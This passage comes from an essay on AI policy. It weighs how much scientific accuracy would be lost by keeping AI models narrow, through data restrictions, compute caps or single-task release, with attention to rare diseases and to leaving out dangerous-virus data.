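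Drexler proposed his services model before language models became a common starting point for other systems. His later article, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, extended it to include them. A general model can be one service among many, and it can use narrow tools for work it does badly. A chemist might ask about a molecule in English, and the language model could pass the molecule to a toxicity predictor and explain the result. In that arrangement, better general models could increase demand for narrow ones.

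Narrow tools still do better on some tasks that need precision, such as outlining blood vessels in the eye. The SEE and licensing tests consist of questions, so they don't show whether a general language model could replace a fluid simulator or an interatomic potential.

The effect on a company depends on whether its competitors face the same limits. If one company voluntarily builds only narrow models, it may lose customers to rivals that sell a general assistant. If a law applies to everyone, no rival gains an advantage, but they all lose the scientific results that only a general model could have produced. Branwen's argument about competition is therefore strongest against voluntary restraint and against laws that apply in only some countries.

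### Who would pay

Restricting training to one field would mostly hurt people who can't collect more data. Large drug companies gained relatively little from pooling data, and they can pay for more experiments. A university group studying a new material may be able to run only a few dozen quantum-mechanical calculations, and it gains much more from a model pretrained on other people's calculations.

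Rare diseases are the hardest case. If a disease has 60 patients on record worldwide, then at an exponent of 0.3, a 20% lower error is equivalent to having data from about 66 more patients. Those patients don't exist, so the cost of giving up the gain can't be expressed in money.

Keeping models narrow would not hold back research on every rare disease, however. Transfer needs related data, and some diseases have few close relatives. A rare form of a common cancer would probably benefit more from broad training than a disease with an unusual cause would. Transfer also needs some data on the disease itself, which may not exist for the rarest diseases.

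### The cheapest limits

The possible limits differ a great deal in how much accuracy they would sacrifice:

| Limit | Likely loss of accuracy in scientific predictions |
|---|---|
| People approve and run every experiment | None from lost transfer, though some research would be slower |
| The released model does one job | Little, if developers can still pretrain on broad data |
| A cap of 10²⁷ operations | Probably none for models trained only on scientific data |
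| No general text in training | Uncertain. Text helped one small model as a starting point and hurt it when it stayed in the mixture |
| Data from one field only | Small where data is plentiful, but large for some tasks with little data |
| Data from one task only | Largest, since even closely related data is off limits |

The limits that reduce accuracy the least are also among the easiest to undo. Anyone with a copy of a passive model can write a program that acts on its predictions, and anyone with its weights can fine-tune it for another job. Aguirre advises regulators to assume that people will remove any safeguard they can from a widely available model. Leaving data out of training is harder to reverse, because someone has to find the missing data and pay for more training.

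Keeping a fluid model narrow hardly matters, since there is little to gain from adapting it to other uses, but narrowing a broad biology model matters a lot. A developer could leave out only the data on dangerous viruses, which would preserve most of the transfer to cancer, crops and rare genetic diseases. The loss would mainly affect vaccine and antiviral research, where a separate model with restricted access could still use the full data.
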